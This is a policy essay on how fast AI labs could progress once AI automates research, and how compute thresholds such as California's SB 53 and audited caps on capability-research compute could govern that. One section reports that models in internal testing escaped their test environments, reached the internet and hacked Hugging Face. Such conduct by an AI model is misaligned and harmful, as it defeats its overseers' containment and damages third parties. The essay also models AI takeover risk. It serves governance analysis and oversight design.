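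His estimate assumes that extra research compute costs about the same however much the laboratory already uses. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post, AI would get the full 80% only if that cost rose about 2.5 times with each doubling. According to the same summary, he thinks METR saw no shortage of experiment compute because Anthropic can add more.

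That would be much harder with a fixed number of chips. A laboratory that uses a quarter of its chips for research can at most quadruple its research compute, and only by shutting down everything else. Anthropic was still adding compute while METR measured its progress, so METR's finding is weaker evidence about a takeoff on fixed chips than it first appears.

Another explanation hardly involves AI researchers. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, perhaps because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. This explanation would weaken the case for a feedback loop, since a laboratory can adopt a given method only once. It matters less for compute rules, because the gain would still have come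 from a better method rather than from faster growth in training compute.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss and its research agents

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures for pretraining loss, which show a sharper break. The logarithm of perplexity, a common way of expressing loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and about 14% a year after it.

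The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation for this than AI speeding up research. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem. It could then apply two years of human research all at once and do several larger training runs on the compute it had built up over that time. gw isn't certain of this but thinks other explanations should be measured against it.

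If gw is right, the data are weak evidence for automated research but good evidence that a laboratory can make sudden progress on chips it already has. Unused methods and spare compute can accumulate for years and then produce gains within months.

The break in loss also doesn't show up in broader capability indices. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output. A model that predicts text much better may not gain as much from long reasoning.

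In September 2026, OpenAI also reported on the AI agents that help with its research. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and that people still set the research priorities. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the available compute had also grown a lot, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from agents.

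The evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but it is weaker for OpenAI. None of it comes from a laboratory whose stock of chips stayed fixed, so estimates of how fast such a laboratory could progress still depend mostly on models like the one above.

### How much of its fleet a laboratory needs for one run

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision often used in training, and a well-run training job gets about 40% of that. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents would therefore perform

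1.74 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 40 hours. With 5% of the fleet (87,000 chips), it takes 33 days.

| Size of run (FLOP) | 5% of OpenAI's fleet | 20% | The whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 3.3 days | 20 hours | 4 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 33 days | 8.3 days | 1.7 days |
| 10²⁷ | 11 months | 83 days | 17 days |
| 10²⁸ | 9 years | 2.3 years | 5.5 months |

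The last column is theoretical because the chips are spread across many data centres with different owners, and much of the fleet serves customers. But the first two columns are realistic, and they show that a laboratory of this size can train a 10²⁶ FLOP model about every month with a small share of its chips. SpaceXAI, which has the smallest of the five large American fleets, could train one in about three months with 5% of its chips.

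The fixed number of chips starts to limit training at 10²⁸ FLOP, which would take even a fifth of the fleet more than two years. If better software made training ten times as efficient, the laboratory could get the same capability from 10²⁷ FLOP, which takes 83 days on a fifth of the fleet.

### Which rules miss these gains

Even a complete halt to chip sales wouldn't affect the fleet in the table, which is already running. Export controls also don't apply to an American laboratory that buys American chips for a data centre in the United States. Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, argued more broadly that algorithms would keep improving even under perfect limits on compute. He concluded that governments should start slowing AI down well before the dangerous stage, since they couldn't hold it just short of that stage indefinitely.

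Refusing permits for new data centres would also come too late. A very large data centre takes a year or more to build, so a laboratory in a six-month takeoff would have only the sites it started with, and refusing every application in that time would affect only what happened afterwards.

Thresholds per training run apply to installed chips, but they are poorly suited to a fast takeoff on those chips because they count only training compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that most existing rules assume new capabilities come mainly from larger pretraining runs. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative training compute. Caputo thinks that wording would have to be stretched considerably to include the compute that reasoning models use to answer questions.

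A laboratory's research could also stay below a threshold without anyone trying to evade it. Ten thousand experiments of 10²² FLOP each add up to 10²⁶ FLOP, about a month's work for 5% of OpenAI's fleet, but each experiment uses only a thousandth of the European threshold. If one of them led to a training method ten times as efficient, a model that would have needed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be trained with 3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

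A large laboratory would usually already have duties under these laws because of its earlier models, and those duties may include reporting dangerous capabilities. So the government can still use a threshold to identify the laboratory, but not to tell that takeoff has begun.

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits on pretraining loss. These would account for better algorithms, which lower the loss whatever the number of chips. But they would miss the difference between GPT-4o and o3 because, as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also worries that laboratories held at a loss limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, or use the time to find better training methods.

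A company can also set a threshold on the pace of progress. Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, has a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the acceleration plausibly comes from AI rather than from more compute or other inputs. Gains on fixed chips can trigger this threshold, but its weakness is that the company does the measuring. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

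### Rules on how laboratories use their chips

A rule on the use of installed compute applies to the chips themselves, whatever they run, so a laboratory is still covered when its software improves. IFP suggests one version, in which a government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a laboratory exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building applications or making AI research safer. The chips would stay in use, so this would cost a laboratory less than shutting them down.

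Tadepalli also thinks his argument favours limits on research compute. Under his formula, halving the compute for experiments would slow software progress by only 27% if the amount of labour stayed the same. Undoing a doubling in the speed of progress would mean cutting experiment compute by almost four-fifths.

The limit would be far more effective if it covered the chips that run the AI researchers as well as those used for the training and experiments they plan. Halving the chips that run the AI researchers would roughly halve the AI labour, so if AI did nearly all the research, halving both kinds of compute would halve its pace.

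In this scenario, such a rule would need to cover only one or two developers, although a government might also need the cooperation of the cloud companies they rent from. The rule would be difficult to enforce because it requires access to audit what the chips are doing, since an internal AI researcher and a paying customer can run the same model on the same kind of chip. According to Bot Mutiny, METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic now proposes that the public be able to see how laboratories allocate compute, and it plans to have outside evaluators verify such figures.

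### What chip controls can still do

Chip controls remain useful against laboratories that start late. A newcomer with 50,000 H100s would need about 19 months for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which OpenAI's fleet could in principle finish in 17 days. If the newcomer can't buy more chips, it will probably miss a six-month takeoff unless it obtains the leader's methods or weights. Gloor likewise expected high compute costs to hold back new entrants, and thought people overstated how easily such entrants would catch up.

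Chip controls also limit the leader's later growth, much more in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. Suppose a laboratory would otherwise quadruple its compute every year, as OpenAI has recently done. If deliveries stop when takeoff begins, the laboratory will have half the chips it would have had after six months, and one sixty-fourth after three years. By Greenblatt's formula, having fewer chips for experiments would make research 27% slower after six months and 85% slower after three years if labour were unaffected. The real effect would be larger, because fewer chips also means fewer AI researchers.

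If an early cap on training runs keeps laboratories from using chips or money they already have, they may later be able to scale up very quickly, much as gw thinks OpenAI did in 2026. Gloor accepted that larger runs now could make a later takeoff slower, but only if transformative AI needed so much compute that laboratories would reach their spending limits first. He thought it would be unwise to rely on that.

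IFP wants tighter chip controls for a different reason, which is to extend the American lead over China and give the government more time to manage the risks of automated research. A one-year lead would let an American laboratory pause for several months during a takeoff and still be ahead. But the controls wouldn't make it pause, so the government would also need a rule on how the laboratory uses the chips it has.

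## California's threshold and the models below it

To place duties on the right laboratory during takeoff, a government needs a legal test that identifies it. California already has such a test in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The act applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Few developers use that much compute to train a model, and some of the world's best models require less.

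### Who SB 53 covers

Under the definitions that the California Department of Technology reproduces, a "frontier model" is a foundation model (a general model that people adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. If a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to pretrain a model and another 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

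A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started training, such a model using that much compute themselves. A small company that fine-tunes someone else's very large model therefore seems not to be covered by the law. A laboratory that has started a large enough training run is a frontier developer even if it never releases the model.

The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A committee of the California Assembly first set this figure at $100 million to avoid overburdening startups. Legislators later raised it in response to opponents' concerns, according to a second analysis for the California Assembly (2025).

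Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report on each frontier model they release. Developers over the compute line but under the revenue line publish only a high-level report. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, according to the National Law Review. It sets no standard for how well a developer must manage such risks. Large developers also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). In a six-month takeoff, the state would receive about two summaries from each.

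Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 1% of the cost of the run.

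The law also takes few state resources to enforce, since officials mostly receive documents. Legislators removed a provision that would have required independent audits starting in 2030, so the state depends on what developers disclose and on employees who report problems, whom the law protects from retaliation.

In practice, the law probably covers the five American developers with the most compute and few others. Each of the five could train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in about three months or less with 5% of its chips, and each belongs to a company with revenue well over $500 million. The latest models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, were below the threshold when the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed the law in October 2025, but US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

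New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, now has the same compute and revenue tests as California's law, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered some smaller models distilled from a frontier model, if they cost at least $5 million to train. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the Illinois law as another inspired by California's. A laboratory that sells its models nationally may therefore have to submit similar documents to three states, but the New York and Illinois laws probably add few developers to those that California already covers.

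### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

In early December 2026, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of those models were at the frontier. Anthropic wants a lower threshold, but McCandlish was also admitting that the current law doesn't cover most of the company's own products.

In a 2025 note that the blogger Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At the rental price above, $30 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. Some presumably were, but most of the 2026 releases still stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP.

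A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token takes about 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token to train, three times as much as to run. Training it on 50 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer could use the same amount again for reinforcement learning and still be well below California's threshold. Laboratories have a commercial reason to keep models this small, because a larger model costs more each time a customer uses it. A small model can also learn from a larger one through distillation, and California's definition doesn't mention the compute that went into the larger model.

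Anthropic is very likely still a large frontier developer, because a single model above 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to make it one. But the duty to report on each new frontier model doesn't apply to models below that threshold. The gap McCandlish described is therefore mainly in which models the law covers, rather than which companies, and lowering the threshold would give the state much more information about companies it already regulates.

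This matters most in a fast takeoff, when the state will already know which laboratories are pulling ahead but will need to know which of their models is doing the research. That model could well be below the threshold.

### Incidents the law did not reach

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later and that none of these incidents triggered California's law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the Hugging Face hack did not meet the reporting threshold.

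The incident may have fallen outside SB 53's reporting requirement for a reason unrelated to FLOP. The law requires developers to report loss of control over a frontier model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and apparently nobody was hurt. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor those models for behavior that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential data. This would close a gap in what counts as an incident and when, and it would help whether the threshold was 10²⁶ or 10²⁵ FLOP.

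McCandlish, however, cites a California review that found that relying on the compute threshold alone had left some incidents out of scope. The review is probably the 85-page report that the state's Government Operations Agency released in November 2026. If most Claude models fall below 10²⁶ FLOP, an incident involving one of them could fall outside the law however much harm it did, so both explanations may be right for different incidents.

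The report's recommendations would change the number of covered parties far more than a tenfold change in the threshold would. As summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors without human input. The cap would matter to the few laboratories that can automate their research, but baseline standards for "all AI companies" would apply to thousands of firms if lawmakers took the phrase literally.

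None of this is law yet. According to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026), Newsom plans an executive order that would let state agencies prepare for new AI safety bills before the legislature passes them.

### The dispute over 10²⁵ FLOP

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP that would apply only to large developers. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked the threshold on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that leading frontier models take about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, so the rule would reach developers of much less capable systems. He also argued that the rule would help the companies already leading,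 because rich laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small firms and independent developers.

On its own, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would do much of what Sacks fears. A training run of that size costs about $14 million at the rental price above, and a well-funded startup can afford that. If computing power per dollar keeps growing 1.3-fold each year, the price will drop to about $6 million in three years. According to an Epoch AI count cited by Rijo, 12 developers had disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, and far fewer models were above 10²⁶.

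Limiting the rule to large developers removes most of this problem. If "large" means what it means in California, a startup with $50 million in revenue, an independent developer or a university could train a 10²⁵ FLOP model without any duties under the rule. Sacks doesn't address this limit in the remarks that EconoTimes reports.

McCandlish's disclosure also weakens the premise about less capable systems. If some frontier models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, they were less than ten times above the proposed line, rather than a hundred times. In that case, training compute is a poor guide to whether a model is behind the frontier.

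Sacks's side could still reply that fixed costs favour the richest firms even among large ones. A hypothetical compliance bill of $5 million a year is 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 0.01% for one that takes in $50 billion. They could also point out that the revenue test counts all of a company's sales, so it could cover a carmaker or a bank that trains one mid-sized model and is far from the frontier. And a startup would know that it would face the full duties at $500 million in revenue.

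A more serious reply is that the exemption may not last. If a 10²⁵ FLOP model is dangerous enough to regulate when Google trains it, it is just as dangerous when a startup does. The first serious incident at an exempt company would create pressure to lower the revenue test, which could bring small firms under the rule. California's legislators have already changed that number once, though they raised it fivefold.

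How good this reply is depends on the rule's purpose. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. A government can learn a lot from the ten largest developers alone, so the exemption makes sense for that purpose and could be permanent. It makes much less sense for a rule meant to keep a dangerous capability from spreading.

Lowering the threshold also helps only for a limited time. If training efficiency triples each year, a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take 10²⁵ in about two years, and with tenfold yearly gains it would take one year. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points to the opposite effect, that more models will cross a fixed threshold as computing improves and investment grows. Both can happen at once, so that the law covers more developers but no longer covers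 models with the capabilities that first worried legislators.

### Choosing by training run, company or capability

The earlier hypothetical case of 58 developers shows how the tests differ. Three can afford runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, five can afford exactly 10²⁶ and fifty can afford 4 × 10²⁵. Suppose only the eight with the largest budgets have revenue above $500 million, every developer trains the largest model it can, and budgets stay fixed. As before, a dangerous capability needs 10²⁷ FLOP at first, and efficiency triples every year.

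| Who the rule covers | At the start | After 3 months | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone above 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Anyone above 10²⁵ FLOP | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Large companies above 10²⁵ FLOP | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Anyone able to train a model with the capability | 1 | 3 | 58 |

In this example, California's threshold works well for a takeoff of three months, while a lower threshold for everyone would cover 55 developers who can't yet build the dangerous model. After three years, 58 developers can build it, and California's threshold misses 55 of them while Anthropic's version misses 50. Only the capability test keeps covering the developers who can build the dangerous model, but the number the regulator must oversee grows from one to 58.

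The example assumes that the leading laboratories train large models. If a leader's most capable model is small, as some of Anthropic's were, the 10²⁶ threshold can fail to cover it even when only one laboratory matters.

California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions each year and favor tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute does well on the first two criteria because it is a single number that developers plan in advance. It is harder for outsiders to verify because they need records from the developer or its cloud provider.

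Revenue is easier to verify, since companies already keep accounts for the tax authorities. But a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no revenue would not count as a large developer, even if it were the first to enter takeoff. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales grew sharply during a six-month takeoff might not count as large until the takeoff was over.

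Spending is a better measure for that case. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a Michigan bill has no compute threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. It would include the laboratory without a product, along with its cheaper models. Under a proposed California ballot measure, a new commission would also regulate companies, specifically those that do substantial AI research in the state and are above a certain scale (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). Such rules cover a laboratory whatever it trains, which is an advantage when few actors matter. But they leave out small developers, which is a problem when many actors matter, because small developers can by then do what only the leaders could do before.

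A capability test does worst on the department's criteria. Nobody knows for certain what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it, and outsiders can check the result only if they get access to the model. A government could place testers in two laboratories, but to cover 58 it would need either a large testing industry or a cheap way to decide whom to test first. A low compute threshold could provide the latter. Every developer above 10²⁵ FLOP would run a standard set of tests, and only those whose models showed dangerous abilities would take on the full duties. This wouldn't fully satisfy Sacks, because small firms would still have to pay for the tests, but most of them would have no other costs under the rules.

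The number of developers covered also depends on whether the test is absolute or relative. A model meets an absolute test if it can do a particular thing, such as help someone make a biological weapon, and more developers have such models every year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a relative definition, which Rijo quotes: a frontier model outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. That covers roughly the developers less than a year behind the leader. In a slow takeoff, the standard rises as the leading models improve, so the number of developers above it could stay small. In a six-month takeoff, the standard would hardly change, because no model from the takeoff would have been widely deployed for a year. Every developer that could beat last year's models would still count, however far it had fallen behind the leader.

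Any fixed threshold also needs someone who can change it. An early draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Legislators removed that power and told the Department of Technology to make recommendations instead. The first are due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, and only the legislature can act on them. A six-month takeoff could start after one annual report and end before the next. A three-year takeoff would leave time for about three reports. But to keep up with threefold yearly efficiency gains over those three years, legislators would have to lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the number Sacks opposes.

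## Auditing how a few American laboratories use their compute

California's threshold identifies laboratories to regulate, but it doesn't limit how much of their compute they use to improve AI. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, proposed such limits in August 2026 and, in November, a detailed way to check compliance. The rules would apply to a handful of American companies, and auditors working inside those companies would enforce them.

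### From a temporary halt to a cap on risk

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the government four options. The simplest is a temporary halt to improving frontier models, including models that a company uses only internally. The government could require companies to spend all their compute on running finished models for customers, which would leave none for training. The group thinks the government could order this now with little preparation, but sees it as a stopgap until there are rules that let some training resume.

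Rules could also set minimum shares. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for capability research, which makes models more capable. With 5% of its December 2025 fleet, OpenAI could still train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in about a month, but it would have nothing left for experiments or for running AI researchers.

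The company has to publish its safety work because outsiders can't easily tell safety research from capability research, and many projects are both. If it did capability research in the published share, it would fund all of the work and its competitors would get the results for free. However, a company may keep its best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5%, allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's design, and raise the share to 25% once the arrangement seemed to work.

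The government could instead limit which models may help with AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Suppose a laboratory needs three months to build each model and uses every new model to build the next. It would produce four generations a year without the rule and one with it. If each generation took a year to build, the rule would lengthen the cycle only from 12 months to 21. The rule therefore slows a fast takeoff about fourfold and a slow one less than twofold. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, because people who doubt that takeoff will be fast have less reason to oppose the rule.

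In August, the group advised choosing either minimum shares or the delay. By November, its members saw more value in using both. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a post on the forum LessWrong, elifland and romeo (2026) judged a cap on research compute to be about as good as a delay or slightly better. Politics aside, they would combine the two, because the cap takes effect immediately and the delay has more effect later.

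The last August option is a cap on risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, which would have to stay below a limit. In the group's example, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk, which the rule cuts to about 40%. With three frontier companies, a 40% total risk averages roughly 1% per company per month.

The limit has to be stricter if there are more companies. If *n* companies each run an independent monthly risk *p* for *m* months, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵐ. At 1% a month for 18 months, the total is 42% with three companies, 84% with ten and over 99% with thirty. To keep the total at 40%, each of ten companies would have to stay below 0.28% a month, and each of thirty below 0.1%. Assessors probably couldn't tell such small risks apart. Even with three companies, the group worries about pressure on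 the assessors and about governments that might abuse a rule based on judgment.

### How a company would account for its chips

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes a reporting procedure and a cap on capability research. A company would log every job run on its chips. Each entry would give the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time, the person or account responsible, and details such as the model or data involved.

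The company would then convert the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Any job that improves capabilities counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Capability research includes training, experiments on algorithms and data, and the work of internal AI models that help with either.

Deciding which jobs count as capability research is the hardest part of the audit to define. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but they prefer a narrower one, partly because it lets companies use the rest of their compute on safety. They would also largely ignore activities that use little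 compute, which saves auditors a lot of work.

About every two weeks, the company would publish the resulting shares, its methods and an estimate of the error. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had not counted as capability research, so that outsiders could judge whether it had sorted them honestly. An independent auditor would check the whole report. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, and later move them to documents that carry real liability, such as their financial disclosures.

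They illustrate the result with a company that has no cap and the same company after moving compute away from capability research:

| Use of compute | No cap | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
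| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together fall from 66% to 20%. By Greenblatt's formula, used earlier, a cut of that size would slow research to a bit less than a third of its previous pace, if AI did nearly all of the research and the cut applied equally to experiments and AI researchers.

In the blog post that announced the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think that delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use the year to set up something more durable. They say they aren't very confident in any single detail.

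A rough calculation gives a similar delay. Cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 15% divides research compute by 4.4. A laboratory that quadruples its total compute every year grows by that factor in about 13 months, so it would reach any given amount of research compute about 13 months late. A percentage cap therefore allows more research compute as the company grows. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead recommends a hard cap on a company's total research compute, which wouldn't rise with growth. By the end of a three-year takeoff, a 15% cap would allow a company that quadruples its compute every year to use almost ten times its original total compute for research.

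Dean and Larsen consider their basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown if companies have strong reasons to cheat. With further measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, which for OpenAI's fleet is about 104,000 H100-equivalents, the strictest limits would be the hardest to verify. A company that reports using 20% for capability research might be using 26%, which is tolerable, but one that reports 5%, as under the August minimums, might be using 11%, more than twice what the rule allows.

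Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that any other rule for slowing laboratories down would need much the same records. For example, auditors can enforce a nine-month delay on new models only if they know what all of the company's chips are running, even though the rule doesn't mention compute. Lifland also warns that a rule that covers only training runs would let unused methods build up and cause a burst of progress later.

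### A stricter cap has to cover more companies

The August proposal doesn't define a frontier company, though its example assumes there are three. A rule covering only the three largest users of compute would leave out Meta and SpaceXAI, which would quickly cause problems.

Suppose OpenAI could use at most 20% of its compute for capability research, or about 350,000 H100-equivalents of its December 2025 fleet. If Meta and SpaceXAI had no cap and used 66%, as in Dean and Larsen's example, Meta would use 660,000 and SpaceXAI about 410,000. Both would be putting more compute into capability research than OpenAI, and one of them might well take the lead within a year or two.

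An uncovered company can use more compute for research than OpenAI if its whole fleet is larger than OpenAI's research allowance divided by 0.66. With a 20% allowance, the cutoff is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, so the rule has to cover all five of the large American developers. With a 5% allowance, the cutoff drops to about 130,000. It's unclear how many more companies the rule would then have to cover, but Tesla, with a reported 120,000, would be just below the cutoff.

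This suggests a legal threshold based on a developer's total compute use, set low enough that no exempt developer can use more compute for capability research than a covered one. The threshold would need regular revision because chip fleets grow severalfold a year.

### Illustrative staffing for 3, 10 and 30 companies

The AI Futures Project wants auditors to have about the same access as a company's employees. The auditors would see the company's internal records, evaluate its unreleased models and decide what it may leave out of its published safety work. The proposals don't estimate how many people this would take, so the assumptions below are illustrative.

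Suppose each company reports every two weeks and describes 30 projects each time, or 780 a year. If each project takes an auditor half a day, reviewing them all requires just under two full-time auditors. Add four people to check the logs against the chips and two to test internal models and interview staff, and each company needs about eight auditors. A central office of 15 would write the definitions, settle disputes and make sure auditors applied the rules the same way at every company. Suppose also that each person costs $400,000 a year and has a 1% chance per year of leaking an important secret.

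| | 3 companies | 10 companies | 30 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per year | 78 | 260 | 780 |
| Projects to check per year | 2,340 | 7,800 | 23,400 |
| Auditors and central staff | 39 | 95 | 255 |
| Cost per year | $16 million | $38 million | $102 million |
| Chance of at least one leak per year | 32% | 62% | 92% |

The audits are clearly affordable, since even $102 million is less than 1% of OpenAI's reported cloud bill. Finding auditors would be harder. Eight full-time auditors per company would do about 15 times as much work in a year as METR put into its study of Anthropic, and few people understand frontier AI research and have no stake in any of the companies. Existing evaluation groups could perhaps supply enough auditors for three companies, but auditing thirty would require training people for a new profession.

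The risk of leaks is another reason to keep the number of inspectors small. A company will be more willing to open its records to eight people it has vetted than to a large inspectorate whose staff keeps changing, and one serious leak could make other companies refuse access. AI auditors might help with both problems. The AI Futures Project notes that a company can shut down an AI auditor and erase its memory once the check is done.

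An audit also achieves less at each additional company. Each of the eight auditors would cover about 220,000 H100-equivalents at OpenAI, but only about 6,000 at a company with 50,000. A regulator overseeing 30 companies would probably inspect most of them occasionally and keep permanent teams only at the largest.

Timing makes this somewhat easier. A fast takeoff leaves the government no time to hire, but it probably also involves few companies. If a slow takeoff brings in more, perhaps thirty, the government has years to recruit. The hardest case for the plan is a fast takeoff that begins when many companies are already near the frontier.

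### Rivals outside the rule

The main objection is that companies outside the rule will catch up. Congress could bring an American rival under the rule by lowering the cutoff, but it can't put auditors in Chinese laboratories.

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in capabilities at about four to eight months. It thinks China would need longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American laboratories stopped, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. The United States could use that year and then speed up again if China was about to overtake it. China might also choose to slow down. American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services, so if they race ahead, China could steal the best models. The group thinks that slowing down while improving security might leave the United States with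 a larger lead when it matters most.

The group accepts that a purely American rule can add a year or so at most to a takeoff, and it wants the rule to lead to an agreement with China. An extra year matters much more in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. It could stretch a six-month takeoff to 18 months, but it would lengthen a three-year takeoff by only a third. A three-year takeoff would also give Chinese laboratories time to catch up before it ended.

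Parrack (2026) is more optimistic in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Parrack argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that compute will matter more as AI takes over research and other work. The ratio is plausible, since Epoch AI's figures on where chips are located give about seven to one.

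But a cap on research removes much of that advantage. Suppose that both countries' laboratories would normally put 66% of their compute into capability research, and only the American ones accept a cap. A 20% cap would shrink the nine-to-one American advantage in research compute to 2.7 to one, and a 5% cap would leave China with more. The comparison also holds only if Chinese chips are pooled, and Parrack considers the possibility that China could do this and the United States couldn't. The United States would regain its advantage as soon as it lifted the cap, because it would still have the chips. So the argument supports a moderate cap, or a short strict one, better than a strict cap that lasts for years.

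A laboratory can also avoid falling behind its rivals by taking compute for safety research from customer services instead of capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its compute among these three uses. Taking compute from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, so rivals gain nothing. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, doing this early in takeoff cuts it to 51% in Gan's baseline. Under the same limit on the services customers lose, the best rule Gan tested that also reduced capability research gave a result within one percentage point of that.

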